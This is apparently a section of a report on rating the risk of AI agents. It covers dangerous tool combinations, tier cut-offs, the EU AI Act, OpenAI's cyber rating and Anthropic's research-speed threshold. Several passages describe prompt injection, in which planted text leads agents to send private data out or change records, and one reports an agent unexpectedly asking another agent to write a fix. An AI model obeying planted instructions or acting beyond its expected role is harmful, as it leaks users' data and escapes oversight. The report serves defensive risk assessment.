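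Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, lists some of the same facts in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026). Clinton's team asks what untrusted content an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far the damage could spread, and whether the company can see what the agent did. The last question is a useful addition because a backup helps only if someone notices the mistake before the backup expires.

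An agent can delete the wrong record without any attacker. Clinton considers the risk specific to agents close to zero if an agent reads no untrusted content, but that is true only of attacks through planted text. In one of Clinton's own examples, an agent did something unexpected even though all its inputs came from inside the company. Anthropic had an agent that helped respond to technical incidents by reading logs, posting messages in Slack and drafting reports. In November 2025 the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident after the change, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived and, for the first time, asked another agent over Slack to write a fix.

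A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing controls worked. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can access instead of relying on what they think the current model can do. The model is also part of the setting a rater assesses, because a new version can change how an agent uses the same permission.

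## How does combining tools change the risk?

A set of tools can be far more dangerous than any one of the tools alone, and no formula that uses only their separate ratings can reliably identify such sets. The office assistant's file tool does little harm if nothing it reads can leave the company, and its web tool can't disclose private data that the agent doesn't have, but an agent with both can disclose the payroll. Reviewers who rate one tool at a time will miss this even if they agree closely with each other, so security researchers have proposed rules for combinations.

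### Adding up the tools

The simplest way to rate a set of tools is to give each tool a number and add up the numbers. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, examine this approach as part of a proposal for how financial institutions could keep track of their agents. They weight tools as follows:

| What the tool does | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Querying a company database |
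| Reads from an outside source | 1.0 | Fetching market prices |
| Writes reversibly | 2.5 | Drafting a document |
| Writes irreversibly | 5.0 | Wiring money |

Adding these weights can make a set of tools look too dangerous or too safe. Forty tools that read internal data score 20, four times as much as one tool that wires money. A tool that reads private records and one that fetches web pages score only 1.5 together, less than a single drafting tool. But fetching a page sends a request to an outside server, so an agent with both tools can use that request to disclose the records outside the company, while the drafting tool only produces drafts.

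Using the highest weight in the set lowers the forty readers' inflated score to 0.5, but the pair scores 1.0 and still ranks below the drafting tool. Waghmare and Sufi use a highest-rating rule for the effects of a single call, where it makes more sense. A company that extended the rule to a whole set of tools would rate a file reader and a web reader together as R0 (no effect), because each one only reads. The AI raters that scored escalating chains of actions no higher than their worst single step made a similar mistake.

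No formula can reliably calculate the risk of a combination of tools from their separate ratings alone. Suppose a reviewer considers three tools, each as the only tool an agent has, and correctly rates all three low-risk. One reads the payroll, one fetches web pages and one searches the web. An agent that can fetch pages and search the web is still low-risk, because it has nothing private to disclose. An agent that can fetch pages and read the payroll is high-risk, because it could disclose payroll data. Both pairs consist of two tools rated low-risk, so any formula that uses only those ratings will give both pairs the same result and be wrong about one of them.

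The reviewer could instead rate each tool by the worst harm it could do when combined with any other tool. The payroll reader would then be rated high-risk, but so would almost every tool that can access private data or the internet, and a company could no longer use the ratings to decide which agents need supervision.

### What a bounded formula fixes

Narayanan and Nagaraj reject the plain sum because a long list of harmless tools can dominate it. Their own formula limits how much the tools can contribute:

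Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (sum of tool weights, up to a maximum of 20)

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest tier. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

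One of the 17 agents in the simulation indexes documents with 60 tools that only read internal data. It has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy would give a score of 2 + 30 = 32. The bounded formula gives 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, which puts the agent in Tier 3. Without the cap, the score would be 13.2, still below the Tier 2 boundary, so the cap matters less here than the 0.4 multiplier.

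The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier unless the agent has fairly low impact and autonomy, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that it never can. For example, an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 scores 12.0 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3. Sixteen tools that read internal data add 3.2 points, raising its score to 15.2 and moving it into Tier 2. Tools can add up to 8 points, which is enough to move any Tier 3 agent whose impact times autonomy is at least 12 into Tier 2.

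The formula also has no term for combinations of tools. If two agents have the same impact and autonomy, the one that can read private records and fetch web pages gets 0.6 points for its tools, and the one that can write drafts gets 1.0. A careful rater could make up for this by raising the impact score, which is supposed to include harm that an attacker causes through the agent. But Narayanan and Nagaraj's example for the lowest impact score is an agent that only retrieves information. A rater who followed that example could easily give the agent with the two reading tools an impact score of 1.

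If an agent fails its behavioral test, the framework also penalizes every agent that depends on its output. In the simulation, a trading agent's failure raised a report-formatting agent's score from 4.8 to 29.8. This helps trace the effects of a known failure. It doesn't detect a dangerous combination of agents that have all passed their tests, although Narayanan and Nagaraj list such combinations among the gaps in existing risk management.

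### Two valid bookings, one broken budget

Combined actions can also cause losses without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveler loses 900 euros.

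Each booking was valid and within the budget. A rule requiring approval for payments over 1,000 euros would have allowed both. If the agent had booked the flight first and then checked the budget, it would have seen that only 600 euros were left for a hotel. The risk of the same two calls can therefore depend on their timing. Checking the total before buying anything would prevent the loss, but that check has to cover the whole task rather than either booking alone.

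Reversibility can depend on other actions too. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent explores two plans at once, reserving a room under one and sending invitations that name the room under the other. The agent then drops the first plan and cancels the reservation. The cancellation works, but the guests now have invitations to a room that is no longer booked. A reviewer who rated the reservation alone would have been right to call it reversible.

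Some properties can't be assigned to a single action. Two actions commute if they have the same result in either order. Two deposits into an account commute, but two programmers' incompatible changes to the same file generally don't. Trofimov and Novikov point out that commutativity is a property of pairs of operations, and that it often depends on the circumstances. For example, two withdrawals may both succeed in either order only if the account has enough money for both. The Model Context Protocol's annotations describe one tool at a time, so a toolmaker can't use them to record that a tool is safe to use alongside one tool but not another.

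### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew long before anyone built AI agents that a new permission could make an existing program dangerous. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he called a "nearly true story". It took place at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers, and involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler could write debugging notes to any file a user named. Tymshare also wanted it to collect usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write files in its own system folder, which also held the billing records. A user then named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The user had no authority to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

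Hardy argues that the code for writing the notes was correct at first and became wrong when the company added the permission. The compiler was acting with two sets of authority, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Any earlier judgment that the notes feature was safe became out of date, although nobody had changed that feature. To discover this in advance, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

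Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also grew until they contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to combine the name of a file and the permission to use it in a single token, known in computer security as a capability. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could only give tokens they already had. Hardy's company had built an operating system on this principle, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the principle does remove the ambiguity that caused the accident.

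The office assistant can be a confused deputy too. If it runs under an account that can read the whole company drive, an employee without access to the payroll file could ask it to summarize everyone's pay. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. A reviewer therefore has to compare the agent's permissions with those of each person who can give it instructions.

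### What an algorithm can decide

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether the system's permissions allow a sequence of actions that would give someone access they shouldn't have.

Their model is a table. Each row is a user or a running program, each column is something they might have access to, such as a file, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are present and then changes the table, for example by adding a right or creating a file. In one example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to run one and read the other. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, can add a particular right to a cell that didn't have it before.

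Harrison and colleagues proved that the question has no general answer by showing that a set of commands can imitate any computer program. The rows of the table represent the program's memory, the rights record what is stored there, and each command carries out one step. They set up the table so that a certain right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program will reach its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

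The proof doesn't prevent anyone from analyzing a particular system, and the question can be answered for some restricted kinds of system.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes | Rules out a command that creates a file and records its owner |
| No command creates anything new | Yes | The calculation can take impractically long |
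| The system follows the 1976 model by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to its size | Applies to one specific design |

Harrison and colleagues admit that systems with one operation per command are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 proof of how hard these systems are to check, and published a corrected proof. The last row comes from *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on the limits of such analysis.

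The general result is most relevant to agents that can create accounts, install tools or grant access to others, because the permissions to be checked can keep growing. The office assistant has four fixed tools and can't do any of these things, so a company can list everything it can reach. But the 1976 question is only about who can gain new rights. The assistant is already allowed to read the payroll file and send email, so it could email the file to a stranger without gaining any new right.

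### Too many combinations to review

A company could try to review every combination by hand. A set of *n* tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The last column assumes a reviewer spends five minutes on each.

| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 111 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 1,735 hours |

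Reviewing every pair and triple in a set of 50 tools would take one person about 43 working weeks. Adding one tool to a set of 20 creates another 20 pairs and 190 triples to review.

Even this review could miss problems, because it doesn't account for the order in which an agent uses the tools or for repeated use of the same tool. For example, if a single tool booked both flights and hotels, an agent could break the travel budget by using that tool twice, with no pair of tools involved.

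It is much quicker to answer a few questions about each tool and let a program search the answers for dangerous combinations than to review every combination by hand. With three yes-or-no questions per tool, 50 tools require only 150 answers. This works if the questions cover the properties that make a combination dangerous and reviewers can answer them consistently.

### Dangerous combinations of phone permissions

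In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel presented Kirin, an early system of this kind. It checked an Android app's permissions during installation against a short list of potentially dangerous combinations. One rule covered apps that could detect phone calls, record sound and use the internet. Each permission has ordinary uses, but an app with all three could record calls and send them elsewhere.

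The researchers applied Kirin's rules to 311 popular apps. They found five with functions so dangerous that people should install them only with extreme caution, and another five that had dangerous permissions but reasonable uses for them. False alarms made up a high proportion of the flagged apps but were few overall. By contrast, Android's installation warnings appeared for most apps. The test didn't measure how many harmful apps Kirin would miss, and rules based only on permissions can't predict what an app will do with them.

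### The "lethal trifecta"

For AI agents, the best-known dangerous combination comes from the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

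The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read. Language models can't reliably distinguish these instructions from their user's. An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out could therefore send that private data to the attacker.

Willison supports the warning with a list of 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data could leave through. The list shows that the problem affects many kinds of product, but it doesn't measure how often agents with all three properties are actually attacked.

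A single tool can have two or all three of the properties. An email inbox contains private messages, and anyone can add untrusted content to it by sending an email. Willison also mentions an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had all three. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious combinations of tools could overlook such a server.

Splitting the tools between two agents doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If one agent reads payroll files and passes a summary to another that browses the web, the second agent has private data even though it has no file tool.

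### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's rule covers only the theft of data, but planted instructions can also make an agent delete files or place orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens two of the properties. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
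- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Meta gives three hypothetical examples of agents that stay within the limit:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer restricts the other one |
|---|---|---|
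| Public travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent visits only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only material from approved authors |

The office assistant has all three properties, because it fetches web pages, reads company files and sends email. The company could take away its web tool and stop outsiders from adding to the files it reads. Alternatively, it could limit which web pages the assistant can visit and have a person approve every outgoing email and every change to a record.

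Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every combination of two properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it can't access private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system. On this reading, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter for its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

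Ayzenberg's reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes the rule depend on how a reviewer interprets "sensitive". Two reviewers could disagree about whether the company's shared calendar is sensitive, and that judgment could determine whether an agent that reads untrusted text and edits the calendar may work unsupervised. "Change state" is also ambiguous. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether the phrase includes the agent's internal state. A note that an agent saves for itself may affect its later actions even if it has no immediate effect on anyone else.

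Meta published no test of whether people apply the rule consistently or whether it prevents attacks. The best evidence for it is indirect. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks. They bypassed most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. If these defenses are this unreliable, limiting what a deceived agent can do is a sensible precaution, but the study doesn't show that Meta chose the right three properties.

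Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against people who approve requests without reading them. A travel-booking agent that reads only trusted sources would satisfy the rule even with properties B and C, but it could still overspend by booking a flight and a hotel at the same time.

### A rule that tracks the session

A rule based on which properties an agent has can restrict it unnecessarily, since the agent may have a dangerous combination of tools but never use them together. A rule can instead depend on what happens during a session. Waghmare and Sufi's software records when an agent has read data. After that, it treats any call that could send data out as R4 (irreversible) and asks for approval, unless the destination is on an approved list.

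Waghmare and Sufi tested the rule on recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public test suites. The researchers who made the recordings had planted an attacker's instructions in 949 of the runs, and 47 of these attacks succeeded. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the 47 to a particular action by the agent. They checked whether different rules would have required approval before that action. They also checked how often each rule would have interrupted the 1,209 runs without an attack.

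| Rule | Harmful actions flagged, out of 29 | Approval requests in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Track the session | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The session rule flagged 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and required only nine more approval requests. But it flagged those 11 only because it treated web access as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number of harmful actions flagged fell to 18, the same as under the read/write rule.

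The last row suggests that tracking the session contributed little to this result. An earlier version of the rules, which classed every web visit as irreversible, also flagged all 29 actions and made only seven more approval requests than the session rule in 1,209 runs. The replay therefore supports giving web access a higher rating more strongly than it supports tracking what the agent has read. Session tracking might make more difference for agents that often browse the web before they have read anything private.

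The results come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from the 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to an action. A recording also can't show whether the user would have refused a request for approval or approved the harmful action without noticing anything wrong.

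## What do inconsistent ratings do to rules based on risk tiers?

A rule based on risk tiers attaches duties to a band of ratings. If a system is near the edge of a band, a slight disagreement between two raters can change whether the duties apply. In the middle of a band, the same disagreement has no effect. The harm from inconsistent ratings therefore depends on how many systems are near a cut-off, and on whether raters benefit from placing them on a particular side of it.

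### Half a point from the cut-off

Suppose a company requires a person's approval for every tool that scores 7 or more out of 10. Suppose also that each tool has a true score, and that a competent rater's score differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of ratings fall within a point of it. If each rater has a probability *p* of scoring a tool 7 or more, two independent raters put it on different sides of the cut-off with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

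| True score | One rater gives 7 or more | Two raters land on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 6.0 | 16% | 27% |
| 6.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8.0 | 84% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 98% | 4.4% |

A tool with a true score of 6.5 gets 7 or more whenever the rater errs upward by at least half a point, which happens 31% of the time. Two raters therefore disagree about whether it needs approval 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. They score a tool at 5.0 no more accurately, but they almost always agree on whether it needs approval.

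Good overall agreement doesn't prevent this. If the true scores of 1,000 tools follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the same raters would have an ICC of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, far higher than the psychiatrists achieved when they scored AI replies. Each rater would send about 186 tools for approval, but only about 118 would be on both lists. The same problem helped make the maturity levels in AgentStripes unstable.

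### The EU's high-risk test

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels instead of scoring them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists these as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The boundary around the high-risk level matters most to companies. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that classification determines a company's compliance burden and costs, and sometimes whether it can use a system.

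The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can become high-risk:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover, and the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices are in this group.
- Its intended purpose is one of the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring people's credit.

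In the second case, a rater doesn't have to estimate how likely or how severe the harm is, because lawmakers did that when they wrote the list. This removes a major source of disagreement, but it also makes the tier a poor guide to what an agent's tools can do. A CV sorter that can only read files will normally be high-risk, while an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its customer records may not be if nobody intends it for a listed use.

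Raters still have to interpret the exception in Article 6(3), which removes a listed system from the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. Sorting job applications by arrival time is clearly preparation, but sorting them by strength is harder to classify, even if a recruiter reads them all. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor's blog, warns companies to recheck systems they have recorded as out of scope because those systems only rank or filter.

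The product route can also put similar systems in different risk tiers. Luckner and Lauer (2025), in *Regulatorische Einordnung KI-basierter Produkte für die medizinische Anwendung*, note that some devices in the lowest medical class must involve a notified body and can therefore count as high-risk AI. A hospital that makes AI software for its own use doesn't need a notified body, so on their reading that software isn't high-risk. The same program could be high-risk if the hospital bought it but not if the hospital wrote it. Luckner and Lauer, who work for Germany's health ministry and its device regulator, question whether this approach is based on risk. They suggest reading "high-risk" as a label for products that lawmakers want checked more closely.

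### When an agent gains a tool

Medical device law and the AI Act both start from the maker's declared purpose, but they treat a vague purpose in nearly opposite ways. Under device law, Luckner and Lauer explain, a Swiss Army knife isn't a medical device just because someone could use it as one. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a maker presents a general-purpose AI system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude it if the maker's advertising promotes it.

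Applied to the office assistant, the draft would probably give these results:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The maker sells the assistant for "any office task" | High-risk, because ranking job applicants is a foreseeable office task |
| The terms exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows a recruiter using the assistant | High-risk, because the advertisement undermines the exclusion |
| All the maker's materials clearly exclude hiring and the other listed uses | Not high-risk |
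| A customer then connects a recruitment database and has the assistant rank applicants | High-risk, and the customer may take on the maker's duties |

The last row follows from Article 25, under which someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. This rule is hard to apply to an agent. Suppose the customer connects the database only so that the assistant can look up interview times, and a manager later asks it which applicant seems best. Connecting the database left the assistant's purpose unchanged. The manager's question then changed how the assistant was used, although no tool was added. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether and when the assistant became high-risk, and nobody may be checking its classification when the manager asks.

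The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its current draft on classifying high-risk systems also covers complex and agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). But under the draft's general principles, raters use the maker's documents rather than a list of the agent's tools. Sharing the same documents should help raters agree more often, but their ratings can go out of date whenever a customer connects another server.

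Older agents face an extra cut-off, because the Act covers most high-risk systems that were on the market before a set date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. If an agent gains tools every month, someone has to decide which addition counts as a significant change.

### Later duties and late guidance

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

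The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company that follows these standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

The guidance on classification is late too. The Commission had to publish it by February 2, 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but the draft came out on May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft has 451 numbered paragraphs, which gives some idea of how much interpretation a yes-or-no classification can require. The draft isn't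 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In 2023, before the Act was final, the German organization appliedAI made the best-known attempt to apply the test, classifying 106 AI systems that companies might use. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Lawmakers have since changed the test, and the draft guidelines add many examples, so the share of unclear cases may well be lower today.

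The exercise also measured uncertainty rather than disagreement, which is different because raters can agree that a case is unclear or be certain of conflicting answers. Nobody appears to have published a newer study in which several people independently classify the same systems under the final Act. The closest evidence is still the panel of four experts who classified health apps under EU device law, and their agreement was poor.

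### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Some AI companies have their own tiered rules, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target without human help, given only a general goal.

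Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level, so it strengthened its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also places stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard where a missed danger could be catastrophic, but it moves the cut-off without making raters agree more about tools close to it. The company that requires approval from 7 upward could instead require it unless a rating excludes a true score of 7 with 95% confidence. Any rating above about 5.4 would then trigger approval. This would cut the share of tools truly at 7.0 that go without approval from half to 5%, but raise the share of tools truly at 5.0 that need it from 2.3% to 36%. Raters would now disagree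 most about whether tools near 5.4 need approval.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its own test of two Astra models. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute thinks this result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

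Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists some limits of the test. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for rating a capability but means the result doesn't measure the risk from the public version.

The security company Irregular got a more mixed result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where the model attacked real software and hardware in challenges at four difficulty levels.

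| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The institute and Irregular tested models against different halves of OpenAI's definition, so their results don't contradict each other. The institute used its network to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack from a general goal, and Irregular used its challenges to test whether it could find unknown flaws in real systems. A rater with only the institute's results would have found it easier to choose "Critical" than one with only Irregular's, who might well have hesitated.

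The difficulty levels are ratings too, and they seem to have been unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Chance could explain these results if each level had only a few challenges. Otherwise, how hard people find a challenge is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

### A threshold of two

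Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has two conditions, as summarized in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

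Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

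METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's progress. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the benchmark part of this estimate:

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
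|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These measurements are too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below two. The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Two raters could therefore agree on how fast Anthropic is moving now and still disagree about whether its pace has doubled.

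Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The company and its outside assessors thus reached similar conclusions, but this is weak evidence that the threshold is reliable. METR used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic announced its decision five days after METR published. They also relied on different parts of the definition, since METR mainly estimated past progress. If Anthropic's expectations turn out to be wrong, the two could disagree about the next model.

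### What the outside raters could see

METR's access to Anthropic varied widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. For the study of research speed, METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined unpublished data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

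| Rating | Outside rater | What the rater could use | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" for cybersecurity | AI Security Institute | Its own tests of the models without safeguards | A published paper on the test |
| Anthropic's risk from misaligned models | Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal report | The review and a public version of the report |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | METR | The private report, internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | The conclusions and some of the evidence |

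Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the measured acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outsider who knew only about the released models would have placed the company further below the threshold.

Most readers are in that outsider's position. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing the details could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and no second assessor can test whether the same evidence would lead to the same rating. The institute's result has less of this weakness, because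 another laboratory with access to the models could build a similar network and repeat the test.

### Who gains from a wrong rating

Even random rating errors can impose different duties on companies whose agents are equally risky. If two companies each sell an agent with a true score of 6.5, there is a 43% chance that one has to meet the duties of the upper tier and the other doesn't. The company in the upper tier then pays for safeguards that its competitor can skip.

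A company can also exploit random errors by choosing among assessors. Suppose an agent's true score is 7.5, above the cut-off of 7. A single assessor will rate it below 7 about 31% of the time. If the company asks three assessors and reports only the lowest score, its chance of escaping the duties rises to 1 − 0.69³, or 67%, even if none of the three is dishonest or unusually lenient. How often AI companies do this is unknown. For most uses listed in the AI Act they would not need to, because the provider does the assessment itself, supervised by national authorities.

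Providers that assess their own systems have an incentive to rate them too low. The AI Act offers some protection against this. According to Secure Privacy, a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exception must document its assessment and enter the system in a public database, so others can at least see the claim. The draft guidelines also require consistent materials, which makes it harder for a provider to describe a system narrowly to regulators and broadly to customers.

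Companies that write their own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. There can be good reasons for an update. METR (2026) had found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. But when a threshold changes between reports, readers can't easily tell whether a different rating reflects a change in the models or in the threshold's definition.

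Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. This flexibility might produce better decisions than a mechanical rule, but it removes much of the reason for having a threshold, which is to commit a company in advance to a step it may later find inconvenient.

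Ratings that are too high use up reviewers' attention. In the catalogue of 1,000 tools, random errors lead each rater to wrongly send about 60 tools for approval and wrongly let 35 through, because many more tools lie just below the cut-off than just above it. Cautious raters wrongly send even more. People who get too many requests may stop reading them, as some Android users did with installation warnings, and then even the justified requests offer no protection.

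### Why a crude tier can beat no tier

The obvious alternatives to tiers are to apply one rule to everything or to have no rule. The figures below show the drawbacks of each for the same 1,000 tools, about 159 of which truly score 7 or more. They assume that reviewers recognize every dangerous tool they examine.

| Rule | Tools reviewed | High-risk tools caught | High-risk tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
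| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 159 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 159 | 0 |
| Review ratings of 7 or more, error of 1 point | 186 | 124 | 35 |
| The same, error of 2 points | 240 | 108 | 51 |
| The same, error of 1 point, and every maker rates 1 point too low | 90 | 78 | 81 |

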